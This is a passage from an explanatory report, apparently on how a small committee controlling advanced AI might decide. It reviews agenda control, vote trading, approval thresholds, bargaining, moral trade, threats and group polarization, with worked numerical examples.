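Ali and colleagues prove that a chair with enough rounds always gets her favourite policy if, for every other policy, there is some alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This condition almost certainly holds in the standard model of voting on several issues when there are three or more issues. It also holds if she can add side payments and nobody has a veto, because she can always find a majority that gains by taking from everyone else. With side payments, three rounds are enough under majority rule, and in equilibrium she doesn't have to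 pay anyone.

In our committee of seven, a chair with this much control over the agenda could undo most of the benefit of voting. The chance of total cruelty could rise from 1 in 190,000 to as much as 2%, the chance that the chair is cruel. If the members rely on an AI to draft their options, whoever instructs the AI may have that control instead.

Even here there is some protection, because the final proposal must win a majority against whatever is in force at that moment. A chair could never pass a cruel policy that four members ranked below every alternative. She needs members who would accept cruelty in return for something else. She also needs a deadline, because the chair has much less power in earlier models, cited by Ali and colleagues, that let voters reopen any decision indefinitely. A single vote on an irreversible policy is therefore more dangerous than a vote on one that the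 committee can revisit every year.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) show in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that it is much harder for a chair to lead voters to an extreme than to the middle. With two issues, each voter's ideal outcome is a point on a map. The middle of the group is marked by the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the points on either side. If the yolk has radius *r*, one vote can move the outcome at most 2*r* further from its centre, and *k* votes at most 2*kr*. A chair who starts at the centre needs at least ten votes to reach an outcome 20*r* away, and her proposals would have to swing from one side of the map to the other, but she could always get back towards the middle in two votes.

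This limit also applies to a chair who improvises, because each of her steps must win a majority. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the distances between voters, and probably to shrink as voters are added. So a committee of five is probably easier to manipulate than a parliament.

Some of the other obstacles are practical. The chair has to know every member's preferences, the voters have to accept proposals they only barely prefer, and the agenda may have to be very long. A highly capable AI could remove the first and last obstacles by predicting how each member would vote and planning a hundred proposals in advance.

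### Buying votes with votes

An extreme member who doesn't control the agenda can still trade votes. A committee votes on many issues, and each member can give up influence over a minor one in return for influence over an important one. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) reviews the theory of vote trading. In the 1960s the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock hoped that it would repair the defects of majority rule. It does give people with strong preferences more say, but a trade between two people also affects everyone else.

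Suppose one of our seven wants to build a prison where his enemies will suffer for as long as possible, and the other six mildly dislike the idea. Three of the six each have a favourite project that is about to fail by four votes to three, with the cruel member voting against each one. He doesn't care about any of these projects, so he offers to support all three if those three members vote for his prison. The three projects and the prison then all pass by four votes to three.

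The cruel member has to persuade all three at once, and each must want the project more than they dislike the prison. But if a cruel member could always find such partners, the chance that the committee builds the prison would be 13%, the same as the chance that it has at least one cruel member.

Vote trading can leave everyone worse off, even when the voters have ordinary preferences. In an example by Riker and Brams, which Casella and Macé work through, three voters decide on six proposals. Without trading, all six pass and each voter gains 2 units overall. Two of the voters then agree to help each other defeat the proposals they dislike, which leaves those two with 4 units each and the third with −4. The other pairs make similar deals, each of which benefits the two voters who make it, until all six proposals fail and everybody has 0.

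A member who couldn't bear the thought of the prison might also trade away other votes to stop it. Trading favours whoever cares most and has most to offer in return, whether or not what they want is cruel. A fanatic who cares about only one thing has an advantage because he can give away his vote on everything else.

Casella and Macé conclude that vote trading is typically inefficient, and that the gains in some models depend on restrictive assumptions. They are more hopeful about systems in which people can't trade votes but can move their own from one decision to another. These systems also give more power to minorities with strong preferences. If our committee has seven decisions and each member gets seven votes to distribute among them, the cruel member can put all seven on the prison. If the other six members each cast one vote per decision, they have only six votes against it, so to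 outvote him they would need to anticipate this and save extra votes for that decision.

### How many members must agree

Requiring more votes is one way to make trading harder. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, compare organisations that need different numbers of approvals to start a project. In what they call a polyarchy, approval from any one member is enough. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at each level in turn. A committee can set the number of approvals anywhere between these extremes.

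If each of *n* members independently approves a project with probability *p*, all of them approve it with probability *pⁿ*, and at least one does with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Requiring more approvals blocks more bad projects but also more good ones. The table shows this for our seven members, each with a 2% chance of approving a cruel plan and a 90% chance of approving a good one. Both figures are invented.

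| Votes a plan needs | Chance that a cruel plan passes | Chance that a good plan passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 13% | almost 100% |
| 4 of 7 | 1 in 190,000 | 99.7% |
| 5 of 7 | 1 in 15 million | 97% |
| 6 of 7 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 85% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 in 780 billion | 48% |

Requiring unanimity blocks more than half of the good plans to remove a risk that is already tiny when six votes are required. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best number of required approvals rises as the pool of proposals gets worse. It also rises with the size of the committee, though more slowly. If one plan in a hundred in our example were cruel and did a million times as much harm as a good plan does good, the best rule would still require only five votes out of seven.

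That result depends on the members deciding independently. If a cruel plan's supporters share an ideology or are paid by the same source, the figures in the middle column are far too low. In that case, giving a veto to one likely dissenter could be a better safeguard than adding several voters who think alike.

Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, found that the conditions favouring polyarchies seem more plausible than those favouring hierarchies. This makes sense for an economy, where a firm that backs a bad project loses its own money and another firm may take up a good idea that everyone else rejected, but much less sense when a single bad project can ruin everything.

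Their members also share the same goals and differ only in how well they judge a project, whereas a sadist has judged his plan correctly and wants it anyway. The arithmetic of approvals is the same in both cases, but training and better information, which help a member who makes mistakes, may only make a sadist more effective.

### When one member is enough

Well-meaning people can also cause disasters if each of them can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group whose members all want what is best for everyone but make independent errors about whether some action would help. If any of them can take the action without the others' consent, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits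 into Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm, although plenty of other people could have done the same and hadn't.

The chance that at least one person acts wrongly follows the same formula as approval in a polyarchy. In one of the paper's cases, the action's true value is −1 and each person's estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single decision-maker would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. If four people can each act alone, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and with seven it is about 70%. If the seven take a majority vote instead, the chance that the group goes ahead is about 1.5%.

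For cruelty, the formula gives 13%, as it did under division. But a cruel member who gets secret access to the shared AI may be able to lock out the other six and take everything instead of a seventh. The committee then has the same problem as rival owners of separate AIs. Its voting rule works only to the extent that passwords, hardware and loyal staff prevent anyone from using the AI without a vote.

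Bostrom and colleagues suggest that when several people could each take the same action, they should be more reluctant to act alone, and should hold a vote or follow existing laws where they can. Someone who knows that three other people could take the action might act only if the benefits looked very large. This restraint reduces honest mistakes, but a sadist has no reason to practise it.

A serious objection is that many of the people we now admire acted alone against their colleagues' wishes, including Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear that more conformity would have made history go better. They reply that we may remember the successes more easily, and that past societies may have been so conformist that some extra unilateral action did them good. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*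 treats their concession about history as a reason to doubt the whole argument.

A sensible committee might let any one member expose or pause a plan but require several to carry one out. If someone planned a secret prison, a single member could then give the victims some protection by publishing the plan or switching off the AI that would run the prison, and no member could endanger everyone by building it alone.

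A veto can also do harm. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse works in reverse when everyone must agree, because the most pessimistic person then decides. They mention the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union frequently vetoed new members in the early years. A veto protects whatever arrangement is already in place, which helps if the committee inherits a world without torture. But if millions of digital minds are already suffering, there is a 13% chance that at least one of the seven members will be cruel and refuse to let the others free them.

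A member with a veto can also use it to bargain, refusing to cooperate until the others give him something he wants.

### Acting only where wishes agree

In 2004, Yudkowsky suggested a more ambitious rule, coherent extrapolated volition. The term was used earlier in this report for one person's considered wishes, but he intended it for humanity as a whole. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

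If our committee of seven used this rule, the AI would ignore one member's wish for cruelty if the other six would still reject it after reflection. It would also ignore a cruel wish that all seven hold today if they would give it up once they understood the facts. Ordinary unanimity would grant that wish, because it counts the votes people actually cast. A member who objects to a good plan only because of a misunderstanding could no longer block it.

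But the rule still has to settle how much agreement is enough. Yudkowsky thought that a minority's strong, clear wish might outweigh a majority's weak, confused one, and that stopping the AI from doing something should be easier than getting it to act. That gives good protection against one member's obsession, but it also means that a committed sadist might be able to prevent a rescue, just as he could with a veto.

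If Carlsmith is right that people's values could drift far apart as they reflect, all seven members may agree on very little. The AI would then do almost nothing, and the outcome would depend on the default, which might be to give each member a share of the resources or to continue the present arrangements. An eccentric member might be quite happy for the AI to leave the galaxies alone because the members can't agree on how to use them.

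Nobody has built a system that can reliably predict what a person would want after centuries of thought. As with a shared AI adviser, a bias in these predictions would affect all seven members alike. This would raise ρ in the variance formula, and adding members would not correct it.

### Harm that nobody on the committee minds

None of these rules prevents a harm that no member objects to, as with the Roman senators who never mention the slaves. Seven members might be kind to each other and to every human, but all believe that digital minds can't suffer. They want digital workers to do something extremely useful that is agonising for the workers. If the members divide the resources, all seven shares will contain these workers. If they vote, the plan passes unanimously. Nobody vetoes it, and nobody needs to trade for it. Reflection would help only if it changed the members' minds about digital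 suffering.

Widespread indifference can do more damage under majority rule than under a single ruler. Suppose nine people in ten would accept the suffering workers and one in ten would object. A single ruler would accept them 90% of the time. A committee of seven voting by majority would accept them 99.7% of the time, the same rate at which it passes a good plan in the table above, because each member again has a 90% chance of voting yes. The committee makes the outcome more predictable but worse on average, because the few members who object are usually outvoted.

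A veto works much better in this case, bringing the figure down to 48%, because there is a 52% chance that at least one of the seven members objects. Division falls in between, since on average it leaves a tenth of the resources with people who wouldn't use such workers. So voting, which does best against a rare cruel member and rarely blocks good plans, does worst against a harm that most people don't notice.

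The more direct remedy is to give the victims a say. Bostrom and colleagues describe a project that any one of three people could carry out. Two of the three think it would be good, but millions of others would be affected, and almost all of them think it would be bad. A majority vote among the three would approve the project, while a vote among everyone affected would reject it. The paper leaves open who should vote, but its example suggests that whose wishes count can matter more than how the committee combines them.

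Human outsiders could at least fill in a ballot, unlike animals and people who don't exist yet. Digital minds perhaps could too, but whoever designs them might also decide what answers they give.

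## Bargaining, moral trade and threats

Suppose one member of a two-person committee wants to keep Earth wild and cares little about anywhere else, while the other wants as many happy people as possible, wherever they live. If each takes half of Earth and half of the distant galaxies, each gets about half of what they want. If the first takes all of Earth and the second takes all the galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. The philosopher Will MacAskill gives a similar example in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, and thinks such deals are the most likely way to get close to the best possible future.

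A single ruler who loved wild places would have no reason to make such a deal, because Earth would already be his, and the galaxies might stay unused. But bargaining also gives committee members a reason to threaten one another, and a threat can lead to a future that none of them would have chosen as sole ruler.

### How two rational people would split the gains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what deal two people should expect to reach if both are perfectly rational, equally good at bargaining and fully aware of what the other wants. The answer depends on the disagreement point, which is what each of them gets if bargaining fails. A person's gain from a deal is how much more they value it than the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two people's gains.

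In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill values what he gives up at 8 and what he receives at 20, so he gains 12. Jack values what he gives up at 4 and what he receives at 9, so he gains 5. The product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would fall to 56. Bill's larger gain doesn't necessarily mean he did better than Jack, because each person's numbers are on that person's own scale.

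Nash derived the formula from four conditions, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn summarised at a Nobel seminar (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*). Changing the units used to measure someone's satisfaction shouldn't change the deal. No other deal should be better for both people. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. And if they lose options they wouldn't have chosen, they should still choose the same deal.

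The proof starts by choosing units so that each person gains exactly 1 from the deal with the highest product of gains. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of that deal, and otherwise the first one, would give a product above 1. This means extra options can be added to make the set symmetrical without any pair of gains adding up to more than 2. By symmetry, the two people would choose to gain 1 each from this larger set, and they should still choose that deal when the extra options are removed.

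On a larger committee, some members may be able to make a deal without the others. Ray and Vohra (2024) extend Nash's approach to this case. The group still maximises the product of everyone's gains, but it has to respect what each coalition could get by itself. If seven members share 98 units and get nothing without a deal, each receives 14. If four particular members could get 70 units by themselves, those four would receive 17.5 each and the other three about 9.3 each.

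### Trading on moral differences

People can bargain over moral aims as well as possessions. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because farm animals suffer. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, but doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat as long as Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each thinks the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind. An exchange that both sides accept for this reason is a moral trade.

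Even people with opposite aims can trade. Ord imagines that Rebecca and Christopher are each about to give $1,000 to campaigns on a gun control bill, hers against it and his for it. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead. The deal can work even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each then values the two donations together at $500 to their own side, and prefers $2,000 for Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign. Similarly, a committee member who wants to settle a galaxy and another who would spend just as much to stop her could both put the resources into something they agree on.

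Members could also trade because one is more patient than another, or more willing to gamble on a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled.

Few people make moral trades today. A website called Repledge planned to let Republicans and Democrats cancel out their political donations and send the money to charity, but it closed before making any trades, apparently because of unresolved legal questions. Ord thinks the main obstacle to moral trade in general is trust. If Victoria agrees to give money as her side of a trade with Paul, he has to trust that she is giving it, which he could check from her receipts. He also has to trust that she wouldn't have given it anyway, and even Victoria may not know that.

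Powerful AI should make it much easier to check whether people keep their promises. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable and find deals that people would never have noticed. It would be harder to find out what someone would have done without the deal.

A trade can also harm people who have no part in it. Ord thinks this is very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all moral views trade often enough. But a committee of seven doesn't include people of all moral views. One member might drop her objection to digital workers suffering in return for a nature reserve, and the workers would have nothing to offer her to change her mind.

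### A domain instead of the universe

The lover of empty skies from earlier sections is easy to bargain with if his preference is satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources almost fully satisfies it. Suppose he would be completely happy if 1% of the galaxies were left empty, and the committee's only other member has a linear preference, so twice as many galaxies are always twice as good for her. If both get nothing without a deal, the product of their gains is highest when he gets 1% and she gets 99%, because giving him more would leave her with less and not benefit him. If he ruled alone, he might leave the other 99% empty too, because he had no use for it.

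If his preference is also linear, he wants the last galaxy as much as the first, and the product is highest when they split the galaxies equally. Seven members with linear preferences would get a seventh each, just as they would under simple division. The eccentric member would then waste his seventh of the universe by everyone else's standards.

Bargaining works much less well if he wants all or nothing. Perhaps a single inhabited galaxy, however distant, would ruin his solitude. No smaller share is worth anything to him, so the others can only offer him a lottery. Ord suggests lotteries for cases in which people can't combine their projects, and Nash's theory allows them too. Let *p* be his chance of winning the whole universe. If he loses, the other six members, who have linear preferences, divide it equally, so each of them expects (1 − *p*)/6. If nobody gets anything without a deal,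 the product of all seven gains is

*p* × ((1 − *p*)/6)⁶,

which is highest when *p* is 1/7.

This leaves the chance of an empty universe about the same as under a single ruler. If such people are rare, a committee of seven is about seven times as likely to include one, but that member wins only one time in seven.

If each member instead gets a seventh of the galaxies when talks fail, the other six have something to lose, and the same method gives him only a 1-in-49 chance of the universe in return for giving up his own seventh. The committee's chance of producing an empty universe is then about a seventh of a single ruler's.

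### Paying a cruel member to stop

Now suppose two members, A and B, each hold 50 units of resources. A is a sadist who values a unit spent on cruelty at 1 and a unit spent on a harmless project, such as building monuments, at 0.9. B values a unit spent on her own projects at 1. She also cares about A's victims, and each unit he spends on cruelty is as bad for her as losing 5 units of her own.

Without a deal, A spends all 50 units on cruelty, which is worth 50 to him. If B gives him *t* units on condition that he stops the cruelty completely, he gets 0.9 × (50 + *t*) from monuments. That reaches 50 when *t* is about 5.6. B would give up about 5.6 units to avoid a loss of 250.

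The price depends on how much A likes the alternative.

| Value to A of a unit spent on monuments | Units B must pay to end the cruelty |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.6 |
| 0.7 | 21.4 |
| 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 75 |

In the last case, B's 50 units aren't enough to end the cruelty completely. If she gave A all of them, he would agree to move about 33 of his own units from cruelty to monuments. B would have nothing left, and A would still spend about 17 on cruelty.

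A larger committee can offer A more to stop. If seven members have equal shares, the other six together hold six times as much as A. They could give him enough for monuments that he would give up cruelty completely, even if he valued monuments only a seventh as much, though each would rather the others contributed. In the previous section, a committee of seven that divided its resources had a 13% chance of including a cruel member. Trade would prevent any victims in some of those cases, but nobody knows how many sadists would accept a substitute.

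B may also have to give A far more than the minimum, because he knows how badly she wants the cruelty to stop. In the first case, A gains 0.9*t* − 5 from ending it completely, and B gains 250 − *t*. Nash's solution maximizes the product of these gains, which rises until *t* reaches 50, so B hands over everything she owns. This protects the victims but leaves a sadist in control of the entire future.

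What members may do without permission can matter more than how well they bargain. If the committee forbids cruelty unless both members consent, A's best option without a deal becomes building monuments, which is worth 45 to him. Moving a unit to cruelty would gain him 0.1 and lose B 5, so he can't offer her enough to win her consent. B keeps all 50 of her units and nobody suffers.

Trade can also fail to prevent cruelty when a cruel preference is strong but satiable. Suppose A wants to torment one old enemy, which would take a single unit, and he wants this as much as 40 units' worth of monuments. B would lose 5 by letting it happen and at least 39 by compensating him for giving it up, so she lets it happen. With advanced technology, a single unit might be enough to cause enormous suffering.

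Paying people to stop doing something gives others a reason to start doing it. Ord imagines someone who doesn't think animals matter and begins eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to give it up. Similarly, a committee member who would be happy building monuments could pretend to be a sadist to win concessions from the others. An AI that could read his real preferences would expose the lie, unless he had first used the AI to turn himself into a real sadist.

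If B doesn't care about the victims, she has no reason to give up any resources to prevent cruelty, and A spends all 50 units on it. Bargaining can protect the victims only if at least one committee member cares about them.

One such member can sometimes be enough, especially when the harm comes from indifference. In the earlier example of digital workers, one person in ten would object to their suffering. Suppose that treating them humanely takes 1% of the resources of whoever uses them. One objector on a committee of seven could then compensate the other six with 6% of her own share, whereas a majority vote would nearly always overrule her. The committee has a 52% chance of including at least one objector, while a single ruler has a 10% chance of being one.

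### Members who always want more

Forethought expects the largest gains from trade between "resource-compatible" views, meaning views that the same resources can almost fully satisfy at once. For example, some members might care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom. They could divide the galaxies equally, or fill all the galaxies with people who are both blissful and wise. If each side thought such people were 90% as good as its own ideal, each would get the equivalent of 90% of the universe instead of half.

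Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many linear views are compatible in this way. Maximizing pleasure may require one very particular arrangement of matter, and maximizing beauty may require another. A compromise between the two arrangements could be poor at producing either, so people who hold these views might do just as well by keeping their own shares.

Similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. Two people who value worship above all else but worship different gods want the same resources for rival purposes, and each would probably gain more from a deal with an environmentalist.

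Linear preferences may also become more common as people get richer. Once a ruler has satisfied every ordinary want, the remaining preferences are those that resources never fully satisfy. Herd hoped that these would be generous, since nobody can enjoy many galaxies alone. Moorhouse and MacAskill counter this kind of hope by noting that people could collect galaxies for their own sake, make endless copies of themselves or simply want more than a rival has. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which is only about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

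A committee might therefore find it easier to make a deal early. While members still have ordinary wants, a small amount of resources can give them most of what they care about. Once they are all extremely rich, they may have only linear preferences left to bargain over.

Trade also can't help a moral view that no one in power holds, and Forethought lists concentrated power as a major obstacle for this reason. The best moral view may be as rare as the bodhisattvas in Forethought's toy model, in which case a committee of seven would be very unlikely to include anyone who holds it. A majority could also ban whatever a minority values most. MacAskill compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider the best goods money can buy.

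MacAskill's best guess is that the future, if humanity survives, will achieve 5 to 10% of its potential value. He thinks the prospect of moral agreement among some people, combined with trade, is enough to keep the figure comfortably above 1%. But that judgement excludes futures with vast amounts of suffering, which threats could bring about.

### When one member threatens another

Nash's 1950 theory assumed that neither person could affect the other's wellbeing without consent. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended it to people who can threaten each other. Each person first commits to what they will do if talks fail. They then bargain as before, but the disagreement point is now the outcome if both carried out their threats.

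In this version of the example, A and B again have 50 units each, but neither is cruel. Each values a unit spent on their own projects at 1, and B still loses 5 for every unit anyone spends on making people suffer. Without threats they have nothing to trade, so each keeps 50.

Now A commits to spending 10 of his units on causing suffering unless B pays him. If talks fail, A is left with 40 and B with 50 − 50 = 0. If a deal gives A *x* of the 100 units, the product of the gains is

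(*x* − 40)(100 − *x*),

which is highest when *x* is 70. The threat has earned A 20 units. By threatening to use 25 units, he could in theory take everything B has.

A's threat can work even if A doesn't enjoy cruelty, because it relies entirely on B's compassion. B could answer with a threat of her own if there were something A couldn't bear, but there is little she can threaten a callous person with. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the best moral views may also be the least willing to make threats. Such people could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

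In Nash's theory nobody has to carry out a threat, since both people know exactly what would happen and reach a deal first. In practice, the victim may not believe the threat. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, notes that threats tend to be somewhat implausible because carrying them out would hurt the person making them or be irrational. In our example, B loses 20 if she gives in and 50 if she refuses and A follows through, so she does better to refuse if she thinks the chance that he will follow through is less than 40%.

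B may get this wrong. If she refuses after A has bound his AI to act, the AI makes people suffer, even though nobody on the committee wanted them to. A loses 10 units and gains nothing, and B loses the equivalent of 50.

This couldn't have happened if either A or B had ruled alone. A single ruler might face threats from outside the regime, but nobody inside it controls enough to threaten him, and he doesn't need to threaten anyone for resources he already has. The worst outcome under a committee can therefore be worse than under any of its members ruling alone, even if none of them is a sadist.

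Carrying out threats could cause an enormous loss even if it used only a small part of the future's resources. If one unit of suffering outweighs nine units of happiness, using a tenth of all resources this way would cancel out the value of everything else. Forethought finds that most of the moral views it considers are sensitive to this problem. It also says that very little public research on threats exists, partly because writing about them could encourage them, and that Moorhouse and MacAskill haven't studied them closely. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely such a loss is.

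### Agreements against threats

The members could sign an enforceable agreement never to threaten one another, but the means of enforcing agreements can also enforce threats. An AI that always keeps its owner's promises, for example, could carry out his threats just as reliably. At the Nobel seminar, the economist John Harsanyi defined Nash's cooperative games as those in which players can make both enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) studies two people who deal with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts. It concludes that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in that setting than in Nash's one-off game.

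Being able to predict the other side might not help the victim either. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a page on a website about risks of extreme suffering, mentions an argument that the worse predictor can have the advantage. If B's AI can read A's intentions perfectly, A can easily prove that he is committed to carrying out his threat, which would be harder if B couldn't read him.

A ban on threats looks most practical when the committee shares one AI. The members could instruct it to refuse to take part in any threat, or require a majority vote before it did anything that would cause suffering. In a committee of seven, A would then need three allies before he could use it to threaten anyone. A ban would be harder to enforce if the members had divided the resources and each could use their share without the others' approval.

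A would also have to accept the ban. In the example, threats increase his share from 50 to 70, so he might demand 20 units in return for giving them up. The ban would then prevent suffering, but B would still lose the 20 units. A would have more reason to agree if B could threaten him equally well, or if nobody yet knew who would be good at making threats.

It can be hard to tell a threat from a trade. A real sadist who asks for 5.6 units to stop doing what he wants is offering a trade, while a member who takes up cruelty only to get the units is making a threat. B might hear the same words from both. To tell them apart, the committee would need to know what each would have done if nobody could give them anything for stopping, which Ord considers hard to establish.

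Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. A committee member who accepted a ban on threats while weak might try to repeal it after gaining more allies.

Another idea is to make threats harmless even when carried out. In 2018 Tobias Baumann suggested doing this with "surrogate goals". B could have the AI that bargains for her treat some harmless event, such as building a particular kind of useless metal sphere, as if it were exactly as bad as suffering. A could then threaten to build spheres and expect B's AI to respond as it would to a threat of torture. If B's AI refused to give in and A went ahead, he would waste 10 units on spheres, but nobody would suffer.

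B could still lose resources, because the new threat would be as effective as the old one. A would also have to believe that B's AI really bargains as if the spheres mattered, or he would go back to threatening to harm people. And B would have to avoid making threats more profitable than before, since that would invite more of them. Surrogate goals might therefore remove much of the suffering from the worst outcomes without reducing extortion.

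### Leaving malice out of the count

A committee could also refuse to give cruel wishes any weight. In an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), Harsanyi discussed how to combine everyone's preferences into a judgement of what is best for society. He proposed leaving out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice, while still counting the same person's other wishes. In the first cruelty example, the committee would ignore A's wish for cruelty but still count his wish for monuments. A would build monuments with his 50 units, and B would give up nothing.

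The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, building on Harsanyi's work, would go further and ignore both malice and altruism, except where they affect the welfare of the person who feels them. This makes sense if a society counts everyone's welfare directly, because the victims' suffering then counts whether or not anyone else cares about it. But it would be disastrous for the victims on a committee that counted only its members' wishes, because only B's concern protects them.

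Somebody would have to decide which preferences are antisocial. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* defines them by a willingness to make others worse off even when that also makes oneself worse off, and separates this from a willingness to punish people who break social norms. A fanatic who wanted to torture sinners would say he was only punishing people who broke social norms. A devout majority might decide that a colleague's wish to publish blasphemous jokes was malicious. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, raises a similar worry about Harsanyi's exclusion of choices that people make rashly or in strong excitement. Heath considers the exclusion inconsistent with the rest of the theory and potentially hostile to individual freedom.

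Harsanyi's rule also has no effect until the people with power accept it. A gets 50 from cruelty and only 45 from monuments, so he loses by agreeing. If he can veto the committee's rules, he will probably demand compensation from B again. Six members could impose the rule on him by majority vote if he had no way to retaliate. Before anyone took control of the AI, its developers could also train it to refuse cruel requests. A single ruler whose AI obeyed every order would have to apply the rule to himself, and a sadist would have little reason to do so.

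## Whether group discussion moderates or sharpens views

The decision rules above take each member's preferences as fixed, but committee members usually talk before they decide. A member who wants to punish a defeated enemy might accept a milder punishment after hearing a colleague's objections, or demand a harsher one after finding that the other six are angry too.

Discussion can move a group further in the direction its members already leaned, a pattern psychologists call group polarization. In 1961 James Stoner found that groups made riskier decisions than their members had made alone, though in later experiments groups became more cautious on some questions. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found similar shifts in attitudes unrelated to risk. The French students they studied already liked President de Gaulle and were somewhat critical of Americans, and both attitudes grew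 stronger after discussion.

### Arguments and approval

One explanation for why discussion sharpens views is that members hear new arguments. Suppose three people are deciding how harshly to punish a former general. Each knows two arguments for harshness that the others haven't heard, and all three know the same argument for mercy. After they talk, each knows six arguments for harshness and one for mercy, so all three may want a harsher sentence than any of them did at first.

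The other main explanation is social comparison. People want their colleagues to think well of them, so they adopt whatever view the group seems to favour, sometimes in a slightly stronger form. Bär, Kempf and Ruenzi (2010), in *Is a Team Different from the Sum of its Parts?*, review this research and add that people with extreme views tend to be more confident and to gain status in a group, which draws the others towards them.

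The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Somebody could supply arguments for mercy if the members lack them, but a secret ballot might do more good if the members are afraid of looking soft.

### A polarized committee can still be steadier than a ruler

Studies of polarization usually compare a group with the average of its members. To compare a committee with a single ruler, we need to know how much committees differ from one another and how much individuals from the same pool differ from one another. A committee can be more extreme than its average member and still be more predictable than one person.

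Suppose discussion multiplies the distance between the members' average view and some neutral point by a factor *k*. If *k* is 1.5, a committee that starts 2 points to the harsh or lenient side of neutral ends up 3 points to the same side. The standard deviation of committee decisions is then *k* times what simple averaging would give. For seven members, the earlier variance formula gives these results.

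| Effect of discussion | Spread if members' values are independent | Spread if value correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (*k* = 1) | 38% of a single ruler's | 76% |
| Moderate polarization (*k* = 1.5) | 57% | 113% |
| Strong polarization (*k* = 2) | 76% | 151% |

These values of *k* are invented, but they show that when a committee's members already resemble one another, less polarization is needed to make its decisions vary as much as a single ruler's. Seven independent members would need a *k* of more than 2.6, while seven members with a correlation of 0.5 would need only about 1.3.

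Polarization also changes the average outcome if most committees start out leaning the same way. For example, if nearly all of them are slightly selfish at first, discussion will make nearly all of them more selfish.

### Sharing money with a stranger

In the dictator game, one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger, who must accept it. Cason and Mui (1997), in *A Laboratory Study of Group Polarisation in the Team Dictator Game*, had people divide $5 alone and then $5 per person in teams of two, or in the reverse order. Individuals gave away 26.1% on average and teams 27.6%, a difference of about 8 cents. The more generous member tended to prevail, and Cason and Mui thought social comparison explained this better than persuasive arguments did.

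Luhan, Kocher and Sutter (2006), in *Group polarization in the team dictator game reconsidered*, got the opposite result. They gave 90 students in Innsbruck €5 each to divide. Deciding alone, the students gave away an average of 94 cents. They then formed teams of three and had ten minutes to agree unanimously by electronic chat. The teams gave away 54 cents per person. When the students decided alone again, they gave 66 cents. Only the most selfish member's first choice clearly predicted the team's decision, and the first choices of all three members together explained only 8% of the variation between teams.

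The chat records suggest how this happened. In 22 of the 30 teams, somebody argued for keeping more money. Fairness came up in 17 teams, but 11 of those used it to justify giving less, typically arguing that the recipients wouldn't have been generous either. In the longest conversation, two members wanted to give nothing and the third held out for €1.50. They all had to enter the same figure, so they settled on €1. One of the two who argued for giving nothing had given €2.50 when deciding alone before the discussion, and gave nothing when deciding alone afterwards.

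Gifts also varied less among teams than among individuals. The standard deviation fell from €1.07 to €0.56, and the largest gift from €5 to €1.50. But averaging the choices of three random people would have reduced the standard deviation to about €0.62 without any discussion. The researchers had also put one relatively selfish, one moderate and one relatively generous person in every team, which made the teams more similar. So discussion may have had little to do with the narrower spread.

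Luhan and colleagues think the two experiments had different results mainly because Cason and Mui called each team to the front of the room and let its members talk face to face, while the Innsbruck students stayed anonymous. They cite an experiment by Kocher and Sutter in which teams that communicated electronically made more selfish decisions than teams that met. The members of a ruling committee would know one another, as Cason and Mui's pairs did, but might never meet the people affected by their decisions.

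### Whose opinion prevails

A group can also look more selfish than its members even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose five people would like to return 0, 1, 2, 5 and 12 units of a gift. Their average is 4, but the middle member wants to return 2. If the group follows that member, it returns half the average.

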